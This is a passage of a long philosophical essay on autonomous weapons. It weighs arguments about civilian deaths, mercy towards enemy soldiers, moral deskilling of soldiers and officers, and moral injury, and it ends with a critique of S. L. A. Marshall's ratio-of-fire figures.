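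Heller points out that even when soldiers see civilians up close, compassion cannot prevent mistakes. A soldier who takes a farmer for a fighter does not know there is a civilian to pity. Heller cites the legal scholar Gregory McNeal's estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. The share is uncertain. Heller also gives another researcher's estimate of 50% for Afghanistan, and Trabucco and Heller attribute nearly half of civilian casualties there to misidentification. Even the lower figures make it a major cause of civilian deaths.

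This reply holds for compassion towards people the soldier recognises as civilians, but not for restraint towards people he takes for fighters. If the man at the stream had been a villager in a drab jacket whom the sergeant mistook for a soldier, her mercy towards a supposed enemy would have saved a civilian. A soldier who wanted more certainty than the law demands could also have saved him. Restraint beyond the law might therefore have prevented some of the deaths in McNeal's 70%, although nobody knows how many.

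Heller also argues that anyone who counts the civilians soldiers spare in their favor must count the civilians they murder against them, and he thinks soldiers murder far more than they spare. He cites a list of twenty places where, in 2023, armed groups or governments were deliberately killing more than a thousand civilians a year. The principle is fair, but the list is a poor guide to what autonomous weapons would change. A government or militia that wants to massacre civilians would not buy a machine that won't kill them, or would have someone alter its software. The comparison should therefore include only murders committed by soldiers in armies that would otherwise have sent a lawful machine.

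In such an army, a machine might have an advantage. Critics of autonomous weapons say that a soldier, unlike a machine, can disobey an order to kill civilians. Heller answers that engineers could program a machine never to attack anyone it classifies as a civilian, and could prevent a commander from overriding the rule, as Arkin's design partly tries to do. Soldiers can also obey such an order, and Heller believes that they do so much more often than they refuse. But the programmed rule would protect only the civilians whom the machine recognised, so it would not have protected the farmer if the software had classified him as a fighter.

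### Compassion towards enemy fighters

The remaining replies deal with lawful targets. Heller accepts that a soldier may spare an enemy in his sights, but thinks this is too rare to matter much, because nearly 90% of soldiers fire in combat when the law allows it. He concludes that preserving the mere possibility of mercy is not a persuasive reason to reject autonomous weapons. He also questions whether sparing an enemy is good at all, since that enemy may kill someone later.

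Even if the 90% figure is sound, it counts soldiers who fire and leaves out the enemies they let go. Lussu and Graves both fired their weapons in the war and would have been counted in the 90%. An infantryman who shoots in every battle might still spare one man in a year, and across a large army that could add up to many lives.

The military ethicist George Lucas, whom Heller quotes, denies that armies need ethical or humane machines. He thinks unmanned systems need only be "safe and reliable", carry out their purposes without error or accident, and run on programs that conform to international law. This treats a weapon much as engineers treat a bridge, which they test against a specification.

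Lucas's standard is attractive as a way to protect civilians because accidents and errors kill many of them, but it can put enemy soldiers in more danger. If a weapon is designed to attack every combatant in a stretch of front, a more reliable version will miss fewer of them, and the water carrier is more likely to survive if it malfunctions.

### Certification before battle

Someone has to check that a weapon meets its specification. The engineer M. L. Cummings calls this "meaningful human certification" and proposes it in place of meaningful human control, which she regards as an illusion. As Heller presents the proposal, before an attack people choose a lawful target, group of targets or general class of target, and make sure that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as human soldiers could. They then don't have to approve each strike.

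Heller prefers this arrangement because people make the judgments before battle. A soldier in battle decides in seconds and must rely on intuition, which psychologists associate with many of the biases he describes. Engineers and officers who certify a weapon can reason slowly, consult each other and look for evidence that they are wrong. They are usually rested, and they are not under fire. They can also study how the weapon performed on earlier missions before approving it for another. Heller thinks that a person who supervises strikes in real time loses most of these advantages and faces new problems from working with a machine.

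He admits that programmers and commanders have biases too. Their mistakes can also spread further than a soldier's, because a wrong assumption about what an enemy uniform looks like would go into every copy of the weapon. And a platoon commander whose position is about to fall might activate a weapon in as much haste and fear as any rifleman.

Cummings's second judgment also requires comparing machines with soldiers, which hardly anyone has done. Trabucco and Heller call for research to make that comparison. For each rule of the law of war, researchers would list the mental tasks a combatant must perform to obey it. They would then measure how well machines and soldiers perform those tasks now, estimate how far each could improve, and identify the situations in which each would do better.

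In one of Trabucco and Heller's examples, a group of women are cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where the enemy has attacked before. To avoid an unlawful attack, a soldier or a machine must recognise the women's clothes as civilian and see that they wear no distinctive sign of an armed group. It must also tell cutting grass from digging a fighting position, and a sickle from a rifle. Trabucco and Heller list reasons a soldier might fail, including an experimental finding that people who have a gun to use are more likely to see guns in the hands of others.

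They acknowledge that without the research, nobody can say conclusively whether soldiers or machines would do better with the women or with the parked civilian truck in their other example. They expect machines to outperform soldiers eventually in at least some situations. If they are right, judging by results might favour machines for some missions and people for others.

### Risk to soldiers and mercy by design

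The philosopher Erich Riesen makes a different moral argument in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a post on the blog of the American Philosophical Association. He asks only that an autonomous weapon comply with the law as well, on average, as weapons that keep a human in the decision, such as drones. Once it does, he argues, a state fighting a just war has strong moral reasons to use it, because it reduces the burden on the state's own soldiers.

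Bradley Strawser defended remotely piloted drones by proposing the principle that a state should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary lethal risk. Riesen extends this principle to psychological risk, such as post-traumatic stress, and to moral risk, the risk of becoming guilty of a wrong. When an autonomous weapon kills a civilian unjustly, he expects designers, testers and regulators to share blame that would otherwise fall on one young soldier.

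Riesen imagines a strike on three terrorists in a house with three civilians. Either one commander or a panel of eleven people could decide whether to strike, and both are equally likely to decide correctly. Riesen prefers the panel because it spreads the guilt. He compares guilt to pain, and he thinks it is better for a hundred people to suffer one unit of pain each than for one person to suffer a hundred.

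One objection to spreading responsibility is that fear of guilt can make people careful. Riesen acknowledges that drone pilots might kill more people unjustly if they felt less responsible, but replies that spreading responsibility cannot change how an autonomous weapon behaves. That is true once the weapon is in the air, but feeling less responsible may still affect how people test it and how often a commander sends it out.

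Riesen's other argument comes closest to answering the claim about lawful targets. Under just war theory, as he understands it, armies must use non-lethal means when these would achieve the objective without unnecessary risk to their soldiers. Soldiers can rarely use such means because they could die trying to disarm an enemy. A machine could take that risk instead. Riesen mentions John Canning's idea of a "dream machine" that attacks weapons rather than the people who hold them. Such a machine could destroy the water carrier's rifle and leave him alive.

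If armies built machines like that, they might save far more enemy soldiers than people have ever spared out of mercy, and the machines would have better results even by the count that Shany and Shereshevsky prefer. Riesen acknowledges, however, that a remotely controlled machine could take the same risk, so this argument alone does not support autonomy. He concludes that states should keep developing autonomous weapons and not ban them now, but he does not claim that states should use them, all things considered.

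### Deaths that the law permits

Riesen judges an autonomous weapon by how well it follows the law of war. A weapon could lawfully kill the water carrier and still pass that test, even though one of Riesen's main reasons for wanting such weapons is that they could spare such men.

Arkin faces less difficulty because his stated goal is to save noncombatant lives and property. A certificate of legal compliance would measure most of what he wants, provided the tests resembled real battles. Heller's position is less clear. He writes that if autonomous weapons comply with the law at least as well as humans, the only objection left would be one that holds whatever the consequences. But someone who cares only about consequences could still object if a lawful machine killed more people than humans would, as in the earlier infantry example, where the machine reduced unlawful deaths but raised the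 total.

Heller could reply that the deaths of enemy soldiers matter less, or that killing them saves others by ending the war sooner. He comes close to the second reply when he warns that spared enemies may kill again. Either reply would need an argument about the value of those lives, and showing that a weapon complies with the law does not provide one. Either would also have to be consistent with his complaint that a strict ban would rule out autonomous weapons even if they reduced the unnecessary suffering of combatants.

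A weapon could even score better on a badly chosen measure by killing more soldiers. Riesen suggests that an international body might set tolerance levels for civilian deaths, such as a maximum percentage of all the lives lost in a certain type of attack. The infantry unit killed eighty soldiers and six civilians, so civilians made up about 7% of the dead. If it had also killed the twenty soldiers it let go, and no more civilians, the civilian share would have fallen to under 6%.

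## The case from military virtue and the loss of moral skill

Judging a weapon by its strikes shows an army the weapon's effect on the people it encounters, but not its effect on the soldiers who used to decide whether to strike. The sergeant who turned her drone away from the water carrier had to judge for herself whether to kill him. If machines make that judgment for the next thirty years, the soldiers who come after her may never learn how. The philosopher Shannon Vallor warns of this loss, which she calls moral deskilling, in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013).

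### Character and practice

Vallor's argument comes from virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that starts from a person's character rather than from rules or results. This approach goes back to Aristotle, and Confucian and Buddhist thinkers developed their own versions. A virtue is a settled trait, such as honesty or compassion, that makes someone reliably act well. People acquire virtues by practice, at first by copying someone who already has them.

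Vallor uses honesty as an example. A child who practises telling the truth gradually finds it easier and comes to see why it matters. An honest adult also knows whom to tell, when, and how much. Aristotle called this ability to judge what is right in a particular situation *phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom. The sergeant used something like it at the stream, where she had no rule specifying what to do.

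Virtue requires more than skill, because a person can see what mercy requires and not care. Aristotle held that someone acts virtuously only if he knows what he is doing, chooses the act for its own sake, and acts from a stable character. Vallor therefore treats moral skill as necessary for virtue but not sufficient. It is necessary because a soldier who means well but has never learned to judge what mercy requires will often judge wrongly.

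Armies have practical reasons to like this picture of morality. *Virtues and Rules in War* (Rebera and Wood, 2025) points out that soldiers have to act on their own in situations that nobody foresaw, and that even a clear rule needs someone with good judgment to interpret it. Many military ethics courses emphasize virtue for these reasons.

### Vallor's argument

Vallor describes military virtue as a kind of contract between soldiers and their society. It restrains what soldiers do to civilians and, to a lesser extent, to enemy soldiers whom they recognise as fellow professionals. It also gives soldiers a moral context for brutal acts and lets civilians welcome them home. She contrasts American veterans of the Second World War, who came home to parades, with veterans of Vietnam, who came home to an indifferent and often hostile public. Where armies abandon the ideal altogether, as in Rwanda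 and Srebrenica, she expects distrust and fear to last for generations after the fighting.

All this depends on soldiers who know how to use force well, and on her account they can learn that only by repeatedly deciding when to use it, against whom and how much. If a machine takes over those decisions, soldiers lose the practice they need to develop the skill, and they can't have the virtue without the skill.

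Vallor doubts that people can keep their moral skill by supervising the machine, because supervising is a narrower job than deciding. A supervisor may also have only a fraction of a second to veto an attack, and may be watching dozens or hundreds of machines at once. She suspects that these supervisors will have less discretion than air traffic controllers.

Her other answer is about how a supervisor becomes qualified. She imagines software that defends a government's computer networks and asks a human to approve each counter-attack. To deserve the authority to overrule the software, that person should have made many decisions of the same kind, learned from mistakes, and been corrected by experts. But if the software has been making the decisions for years, nobody has had that practice, and eventually no experts are left to correct beginners.

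This would affect later generations of supervisors most. Suppose the army promotes the sergeant to oversee twenty autonomous drones. She has spent years watching front lines and deciding what to do about the people on them. Her replacement comes straight from a training course and has only watched drones make those decisions. The army might therefore see good supervision for a decade and wrongly conclude that supervision works.

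If Vallor is right, requiring human approval for each strike would keep a person involved but may not ensure that the person has the moral skill to judge the strike. She adds that people tend to trust a computer's judgment over their own, which would further weaken the supervisor's role.

### If the machine decides better

Most objections to autonomous weapons weaken as the weapons improve. Vallor's is meant to hold even if Arkin's most hopeful predictions come true. She supposes that robots will one day judge the use of force with far fewer errors than the best soldiers, and says something would still be lost "even if civilians do not suffer more direct harm as a result".

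She compares moral skill to handicraft. Factories can make good chairs, but many people would think it sad if no human could still make one, because they value the skill as well as the product. She thinks moral skills are far more valuable in themselves than a carpenter's, so losing them would matter even if machines made equally good or better decisions.

The comparison with an apprentice carpenter has a weakness, because a soldier practises decisions about killing on people rather than wood, and his mistakes kill them. In the earlier example, an infantry unit unlawfully killed six civilians where an autonomous weapon would have killed one. If an army kept using the infantry so that its soldiers could exercise their judgment, five more civilians would die for the sake of the soldiers' moral development, which would be hard to justify to the victims' families.

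Vallor accepts that fewer civilian deaths must count in any moral assessment of these weapons. She does not say how many lives moral skill is worth, and if it were valuable only in itself, it would probably not be worth many. But she also wants to preserve it because people would still start and oversee wars, and somebody would have to choose where to send the machines and what they may attack. She argues that neither good rules of engagement nor a commitment to "human values" will prevent disaster if nobody in the chain of command can apply them with skill.

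Hospitals accept a similar tradeoff when they let trainee surgeons operate. A senior surgeon might do better today, but the hospital will still need surgeons in twenty years. This reasoning applies to soldiers only if their skill will be needed again, which depends on how completely machines take over and how often the machines fail.

### Keeping the skill alive

Vallor considers several ways to prevent the loss of moral skill. Armies could give up automation altogether, which she calls perhaps ideal, but she doubts they will because the machines are so useful. They could instead rely on the engineers who program the weapons for moral expertise, but engineers don't use force, so they would have no way to practise the moral skills it requires. She thinks textbooks and legal briefs alone cannot make anyone morally skilled, and she doubts that war games or simulators carry enough moral weight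 to do so.

Vallor favours automating only those tasks where human judgment is consistently and gravely inadequate, and leaving soldiers real decisions everywhere else. A warship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles would fit this policy well, since it has to react very fast and doesn't aim at people. She would also use software to teach soldiers, which it could do by pointing out morally important features of a battlefield or showing a soldier how his pattern of decisions compares with the standards of his profession. Her later article, *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (Vallor, 2015), argues more generally that technology can build moral skill as well as erode it, though she thinks market and cultural forces are not pushing towards the better outcome.

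Vallor's proposal differs from a rule that a person must take part in every strike. An army could hand half its missions to machines and still give its soldiers plenty of practice on the other half, while an officer who approved every strike with a click would get no useful practice. Shany and Shereshevsky want the water carrier to face someone who might refuse to strike him, and a sergeant using her judgment on another front would not help him. Vallor worries about whether the army will still have sergeants like her in twenty years. Vallor's argument therefore gives an army reason to keep people in many decisions to strike, but not necessarily in the decision about the water carrier.

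The quality of the practice matters too. Someone who decides every day whether to kill may become more discerning or may get used to killing. In the 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, those who had lost a teammate reported more violations, so experience of war does not reliably improve people. Vallor can answer that practice builds virtue only with good models and honest correction. If so, an army that wants merciful soldiers must care as much about who trains them as about how many decisions they make.

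### Where soldiers learn decency

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, agrees that moral deskilling is worth worrying about but thinks Vallor looks for it in the wrong place. On his reading, she treats military virtue as a separate kind of virtue that people can learn only in war. He quotes her 2015 article, where she writes that words like "courage" become more than slogans for soldiers only "in the actual practical context of war".

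He finds this implausible because the average soldier sees too little combat to build a virtue from nothing. Any military courage soldiers have must grow out of the courage they already had. He also thinks the view is awkward for a democracy. If only people with experience of war can judge how force should be used, it is hard to see how the US Congress could oversee the US military.

Hovd's main example is Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot whom Vallor also admires. In the My Lai massacre of 16 March 1968, US soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in the Vietnamese village of Son My. When Thompson realised what was happening, he landed his helicopter between fleeing civilians and the advancing troops. Hovd notes that before the war Thompson had been a Boy Scout and active in his church, and that he came from a family that valued integrity and denounced the racism around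 them in Georgia. Hovd suggests that a man like that could have supervised autonomous weapons well even without a soldier's experience.

Thompson's life can't settle the matter, since he had both the upbringing and the military experience. He was also trying to stop a crime, so his courage does not show where restraint beyond the law comes from. Another story in Hovd's article is more relevant. In 2004 the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre was with a sniper team on the Afghan border when a girl of about five or six came up the trail with some goats, scouting on behalf of Taliban fighters. As Scharre understood the law, they could have shot her. Nobody suggested it at the time, or raised it as an option when they later discussed how the mission had gone wrong.

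The story supports Hovd. Probably no one on the team had practised deciding whether to shoot a small child, and none of them seems to have needed to. But Scharre says that this was not one of the hard choices of war. The man at the stream is a harder case, because he is an adult soldier who will probably be shooting again by the afternoon. Similarly, a kind person on her first day as a nurse knows not to hit a patient, but she may not know how to tell a family that someone is dying. Vallor needs only the claim that decent people get better at a particular kind of decision by making it. That claim does not require military virtue to be a separate kind of virtue, and Hovd's objections do not refute it.

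Hovd's own account places the danger in the institution rather than the soldier. What counts as a good soldier depends partly on the army's rules, roles and equipment, just as what counts as a good basketball player depends on the rules of the game. When American college basketball banned dunking from 1967 to 1976, players who excelled at it became less valuable, though their abilities hadn't changed. In the same way, new weapons can change what an army does so much that its members no longer see the moral meaning of their part in it.

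Hovd gives American drone strikes as an example. Drones reduced the money, training and political risk involved in air attacks, so the United States could carry out many more of them. Government lawyers defended the strikes by arguing that the technology was not unlawful in itself and that the United States had attacked enemy leaders from the air since the Second World War. Hovd objects that this defense leaves out the scale of the strikes and what years of armed drones overhead do to the people living below. Operators who see one strike at a time can't judge that, so he thinks the loss of moral skill is more likely among leaders than among operators.

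But the leaders may have fully understood the scale and accepted it. That would be a failure of will or incentives, and more moral skill might not have helped.

The two philosophers also disagree about what would count as a loss. Hovd sees little problem with moral knowledge moving from professionals' heads into the design of technology and institutions, provided the institution as a whole still has it. Suppose an army noticed that its best sergeants spared men who were fetching water, and programmed its drones to do the same. Hovd could accept that as progress, but Vallor would still regret that the next sergeant never had to think about whether to spare them.

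### Courage and mercy at a distance

Remote weapons raised a similar worry before autonomous ones did. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2013 that the traditional virtues of a soldier hardly apply to a drone pilot thousands of kilometres from danger. The pilot has nothing to fear, so does not need courage. Mercy requires compassion, and Sparrow doubted that a screen conveys enough of a person's humanity to arouse it. He also noted that remote crews often kill "by committee", so no single member may be free to hold back. Marcus Schulzke went further and proposed that such crews rely mainly on clear rules.

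Rebera and Wood think these critics exaggerate. New weapons have unsettled ideas of military virtue for centuries. In 1139 a church council condemned the "murderous art" of crossbowmen and archers, yet soldiers with ranged weapons went on being brave, loyal and merciful. Drone pilots still need the courage to do what they believe is right when their comrades would prefer they didn't, and people commonly feel compassion for strangers they will never meet.

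Their best evidence is the surrender of Ruslan Anitin, a Russian draftee whom Ukrainian drones hunted along his trench in 2023. He raised his hands and pleaded for his life. The pilots suspected a trick but hesitated. After a short discussion, officers of Ukraine's 92nd Mechanized Brigade ordered them to take him prisoner, and a drone guided him to Ukrainian lines. One pilot said "I still felt sorry for him", although Anitin was an enemy.

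This shows that people can feel pity for someone they see over a video link, and that a group deciding together can show mercy. It is a weaker example of restraint beyond the law, because if Anitin's surrender was clear enough, the law required the pilots to spare him whatever they felt.

Rebera and Wood conclude that distance changes military virtue only in degree. A remote pilot has more time and less stress than an infantryman under fire, and is often in no danger, so armies can fairly expect better decisions from him. They want military education to concentrate on practical wisdom, including the habit of asking what a given program does badly. They think this advice holds whichever moral theory an army prefers, since people who follow rules or weigh consequences also need good judgment.

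This is partly reassuring for someone who shares Vallor's worry. The sergeant at her screen could study the water carrier for half a minute without putting herself at risk, which is better practice than most riflemen get. But she made the decision herself, and Vallor worries about what happens when the pilot no longer decides. Rebera and Wood also discuss autonomous weapons, but their best example is of people flying drones.

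### The cost of killing and of being spared it

Making these decisions harms many soldiers, even if it is also good for them, as assumed so far. Moral injury is lasting damage to a person's conscience from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. Post-traumatic stress disorder typically involves fear, flashbacks and a constant state of alarm, while people with moral injuries suffer more from guilt, shame and alienation. Some harm themselves or take their own lives.

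If machines did the killing, fewer soldiers might suffer moral injury. In *A Taste of Armageddon*, Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar (2022) ask whether armed forces are therefore obliged to replace soldiers with machines. Drawing on virtue ethics, they treat moral injury as a deterioration of character, which a just society has a duty to prevent. On this view, killing may damage a soldier's character, but soldiers whom machines spare from killing may never develop that character. Cappuccio and his colleagues describe the resulting trade-offs for military virtue as problematic.

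In *Conscientious Centaurs*, Alexander (2025), a US Navy officer, takes the three to say that replacing soldiers would be ethically imperative, a stronger claim than the one in their own summary of the article. He doubts that autonomous weapons would protect people's consciences. He expects most of these weapons to work in teams with human operators, and he thinks operators may feel responsible for what the machine does even if they did not choose the target.

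Alexander gives several reasons. Soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan named their bomb-disposal robots, mourned some of them as they would a teammate, and occasionally risked their lives to protect them. A commander feels the weight of a crime by one of his Marines, although he cannot control what each Marine does. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own feels a regret that a bystander would not. Alexander thinks an operator whose weapon unlawfully killed someone could feel much the same. He also cites Galliott's suggestion that losing control over a killing may itself cause moral injury.

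The evidence from bomb-disposal robots is the weakest part of this argument, because grieving for a robot is very different from feeling guilty about what it did. The comparison with the lorry driver is more convincing. If it is right, Riesen has less reason to hope that autonomous weapons would spread the guilt of a wrongful killing so thinly that no young soldier would bear much of it.

Moral injury also complicates the worry about deskilling. An operator who lies awake over a killing he did not choose still has a conscience, but he may lack moral skill, since a person can feel terrible afterwards without being able to judge well beforehand. If an army let machines decide and its people suffered for it, they would have the moral injury without the practice in making such decisions that was supposed to make soldiers wiser.

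### Learning to defer

Vallor wrote mainly about machines that act, but other writers have since extended her argument to decision-support systems. Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, support the use of such systems. But in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026), they worry that if character comes from repeated action, an officer who keeps accepting recommendations is forming a habit of deferring.

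They argue that this can happen even if the software improves his decisions. They compare it to Aristotle's *akrasia*, or weakness of will, in which a person gives in to an immediate temptation against his better judgment. A tired staff officer is tempted by a quick and technically sound answer that saves him the effort of thinking the problem through. But they warn that an officer who routinely ignores a useful tool may lack prudence.

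Their remedy is to train officers both with and without the software, and to teach them explicitly not to rely on it too much. They reason that commanders will sometimes lose access to AI and still have to make a plan, a concern unrelated to the value of virtue in itself.

A decision-support system satisfies the proposal that a person should take part in every decision to strike, because a person approves each attack. But if Ringquist and Thompson are right, that person could approve attacks for years while losing much of the judgment that made his approval worth requiring.

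In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, Güneysu draws on the psychologist Herbert Kelman's 1973 account of why people take part in massacres that their superiors have approved. Kelman argued that authorisation relieves people of the need to judge for themselves, routine breaks the killing into mechanical steps, and dehumanisation strips the victims of their individuality. Güneysu expects autonomous weapons to encourage all three conditions. Soldiers would come to treat a successful machine as an authority, their own work would shrink to vetting and maintenance, and they would learn of the dead as numbers.

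Kelman's conditions could also affect soldiers who have lost no skill. An officer with excellent judgment may stop using it as soon as his superiors tell him to trust the machine, and start again when they tell him to think. Skill that fades from disuse takes longer to disappear and longer to restore. An army would need to know whether its officers had stopped using their judgment or lost it, because better orders could fix the first problem, but the second would require years of training.

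Güneysu claims that early signs of moral deskilling were visible among Israeli soldiers in Gaza. He cites reports that soldiers mocked the dead and filmed themselves demolishing buildings, and that officers normally spent only about 20 seconds on a target that software had marked before approving a strike. But he has no measurement of how the same forces judged before they had the software. He mentions other possible causes, including distance from danger, permissive rules of engagement and years of occupation, and says further research is needed to establish how much of the dehumanisation is due to AI. Software that ranks targets also seems an unlikely reason for a soldier on the ground to mock the people he sees there. Ringquist and Thompson discuss the same war and decline to say whether it deskilled anyone.

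### The evidence for a loss

Vallor herself says that whether a technology causes deskilling is an empirical question and depends on how people use it. In many offices, computers took over filing and copying and left people with more demanding work. Christian Brose, whom Alexander quotes, predicts that machines will similarly take over technical tasks in armies and let more soldiers than ever before concentrate on the ethics of war.

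In the work of Vallor, Hovd, Alexander, Güneysu, and Ringquist and Thompson, the claim that automation erodes soldiers' moral skill rests on theory and on comparisons with other kinds of work. None of them reports a direct test, in which researchers would follow similar military units for several years, automate targeting in some of them, and give soldiers in all of them the same hard cases before and afterwards. According to Alexander, the only data on moral distress from new military technologies come from drone crews, and distress is not a measure of judgment.

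Critics have questioned those comparisons. Guha and Galliott (2023), in *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, ask whether deskilling is the right concept for autonomous weapons. The term comes from Harry Braverman, who used it in 1974 to describe how factory owners broke up skilled work to gain control over their workers. The ethicist Nigel Biggar thinks soldiers will simply become "differently skilled". Güneysu replies that researchers have documented deskilling in civilian work such as nursing, and that it is natural to expect it in armies too.

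Medicine provides the closest thing to a before-and-after measurement. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced software to help spot growths in the bowel. The doctors still did some examinations without the software, and the researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before it arrived with those from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

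That is a large drop in a short time for people who were already good at the job. But the study was observational, so something other than the software, such as a change in patients or workload, may have caused the drop. It's also unclear whether the doctors lost skill or just paid less attention once they got used to having help.

Even if the software did make these doctors less skilled, soldiers would not necessarily lose moral skill in the same way. Doctors practise finding adenomas only during colonoscopies, whereas soldiers can practise patience, fairness and compassion with their comrades, their prisoners and their families. If Hovd is right, much of what they need in battle comes from that practice. But a doctor often finds out later whether he was right, because a laboratory can examine what he removed, while a soldier who wrongly kills a man at a stream may never learn that he made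 a mistake. Moral skill could therefore be either more or less durable than a doctor's skill at finding adenomas.

Another difference is that the Polish doctors had learned to work without help before they got worse, whereas Vallor worries most about a generation of soldiers who never learn. Nobody can study that generation until armies have used autonomous weapons for a long time.

Researchers would also have to decide what counts as good moral judgment. An adenoma is either there or not, but reasonable people disagree about whether the sergeant was right to let the man go, so a study shouldn't simply score her as correct. Researchers could instead record what officers notice, such as the cans in both of the man's hands or the lack of any immediate threat, and whether they can give reasons for their decisions. Armies that follow Ringquist and Thompson's advice to train officers with and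 without AI could collect this information during exercises. If officers who had used the software for two years noticed fewer reasons to hold fire than similar officers who had not, that would be the first direct support for Vallor's claim.

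## How often soldiers have spared lawful targets

Lussu's refusal to shoot the Austrian officer shows that soldiers sometimes spare a lawful target, but one story can't show how often. Much of the dispute over autonomous weapons depends on that frequency. Heller sets aside mercy towards enemy fighters because he thinks it is rare, while Shany and Shereshevsky fear that machines that obey the law would kill as many people as it allows. Such machines would kill many people who now survive if soldiers spare one lawful target in ten, but would barely change the number of deaths if soldiers spare one in ten thousand. At the lower rate, the argument for keeping a human in the decision would have to rest on dignity.

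### What would count as evidence

A case counts here if a soldier had a clear shot at someone, knew he could lawfully take it, and held back for a moral reason. To get a rate, a researcher would divide the number of these cases by the number of all clear and lawful shots, taken or not.

Both numbers are hard to find. Armies count the rounds they issue and the prisoners they take, but nobody reports an enemy soldier who was spared while fetching water. Only the soldier who spared him knows why, and even he may be unsure. Orwell gave several reasons for not shooting, and pity was only one of them.

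Writers have therefore often used a substitute, the ratio of fire, which is the share of soldiers in a unit who fire their weapons in a battle. S. L. A. Marshall, an American journalist who became an army historian in the Second World War, made the ratio famous in *Men Against Fire* (1947).

### Marshall's ratio of fire

Marshall wrote that on average no more than 15% of the men in an American infantry company fired at the enemy at any time during an engagement, even counting grenades and machine guns. He put the figure at about 25% for the most aggressive companies. Later writers usually give his range as 15 to 20%. Jordan (2002) notes that Marshall allowed a figure as high as 30% for at least one airborne battalion.

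Marshall offered several explanations, including fear and a habit of leaving hard work to others. The best known is moral. He thought that an ordinary, healthy man has such a strong inner resistance to killing that he will avoid it whenever he can, often without knowing why. If that were true, most American riflemen would have spared lawful targets during the war, and replacing them with machines would remove a great deal of restraint.

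Marshall said his figures came from group interviews. After a confused night battle on Makin Island in the Pacific in 1943, he questioned the survivors as a group for four days, until their accounts fitted together. He claimed to have interviewed about 400 infantry companies by the time he wrote the book. According to Fredric Smoler's 1989 article in American Heritage, *The Secret of the Soldiers Who Didn't Shoot*, Marshall later raised the number to 603 in his lectures and then lowered it to "something over 500".

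Roger Spiller, a historian at the US Army's staff college, checked these claims. Marshall had said he needed two to four days to interview a company about one day of fighting. At that pace, 400 companies would have kept him busy until the autumn of 1946, more than a year after the war ended. His surviving notebooks contained none of the calculations he would have needed. John Westover, the officer who travelled across Europe with him, could not remember Marshall ever asking who had fired. Spiller concluded that Marshall's systematic data collection appeared to be an invention.

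Marshall was also unreliable about his own war service. Spiller (1988) reports in *S. L. A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* that Marshall often hinted at having commanded infantry in combat in the First World War. He had actually served with an engineer regiment and became an officer only after the Armistice.

Harold Leinbaugh, who had led a rifle company in Germany, took the ratio of fire as an insult to his men and went looking for its source. He found some of Marshall's interview notes in the archive of a Maryland National Guard division. Soldiers repeatedly said in them that they had fired, and the notes contained no question about the ratio of fire. Leinbaugh also collected denials from retired generals, one of whom insisted that all his infantry had fired. These denials are weaker evidence than the notes, since a general cannot watch each rifleman and has his troops' reputation to defend.

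The fighting on Makin casts doubt on Marshall's claim that too few soldiers fired. According to the official account of the battle, which two colleagues edited from his manuscript, the troops fired too much. One morning a man ran along the shore shouting that there were 150 Japanese in the trees, and soldiers began firing at the bushes. Even after he admitted that he had only heard shooting, shouted orders to cease fire had no effect. Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, notes from Marshall's memoirs that Marshall saw this panicky firing but decided not to report it at the time, because he already believed that too little fire was the more serious problem.

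*S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire* (Chambers, 2003) reports John Whiteclay Chambers's 2001 interview with Frank Brennan, who was a junior officer in Korea in 1953 when Marshall visited as a war correspondent. Brennan took Marshall to meet soldiers fresh from combat. About half a dozen tired men would sit in a sandbagged bunker for an hour or two while Marshall asked open questions and jotted a few words on a pad. Firing came up only incidentally. Brennan had read Marshall's book and asked him whether its percentages were supportable. In the interview, Brennan first recalled that Marshall had assured him they were, then paused and said he wasn't certain he had got a definite answer.

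Chambers thinks the famous figure was "probably a guess". Brennan saw only two or three of these visits, years after the war the figure describes, so he cannot say what Marshall asked in Europe. But he remembers sparse notes and casual questions, which fits the notebooks that Spiller examined.

Marshall has had defenders. In *Marshall Continued*, American Heritage printed a letter from a reader who asked why anyone should single out the fire ratio when Marshall had made so many other generalisations from an unrivalled breadth of observation. That is a reason to take his impressions seriously, but they can't support a percentage. Engen also found complaints in wartime reports, mostly from the US Army, about infantry who did not fire. Some American companies may well have fired very little at times.

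Engen found almost no such failure to fire in Canadian records, although the Canadians fought the same enemy in the same theatres with similar equipment. Respondents to Canadian battle questionnaires who mentioned the amount of rifle fire usually criticised men for shooting wildly, and none complained of too little. British and Canadian technical staff also studied how soldiers used their weapons in more than 100 rifle companies between June 1944 and May 1945. They interviewed both privates and officers and apparently noticed no widespread failure to fire. Engen accepts that a report's silence proves nothing by itself, but specialists in infantry weapons would probably have noticed if four riflemen in five were not using theirs. According to History News Network's *Historian analyzes Second World War surveys*, he concluded that the vast majority of Canadian infantrymen took an active part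 in firefights.

### Other reasons for not firing

Even a reliable ratio of fire would not have measured mercy, because soldiers fail to fire for many other reasons. Engen lists exhaustion, shirking and the lack of a visible enemy among them, but he gives most attention to fire discipline, the practice of holding fire until it will do the most good. Canadian instructors told their men to wait, and then wait again, because a soldier who shoots early wastes ammunition and shows the enemy where he is. A company might therefore have had a low ratio of fire because its men were well disciplined.

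In 1987 Russell Glenn surveyed 258 American veterans who had served in Vietnam with the 1st Cavalry Division. He summarised the results in a 2002 article available on HistoryNet. Among those who explained why a comrade had not fired, 80% named fear as one cause, though they generally thought it passed quickly. Other causes were practical. Rifles jammed, and a man at the back of a column in the jungle could not shoot without endangering his friends in front. Medics and radio operators had more urgent work to do, and patrols sent to gather information let enemy soldiers walk past to avoid revealing themselves.

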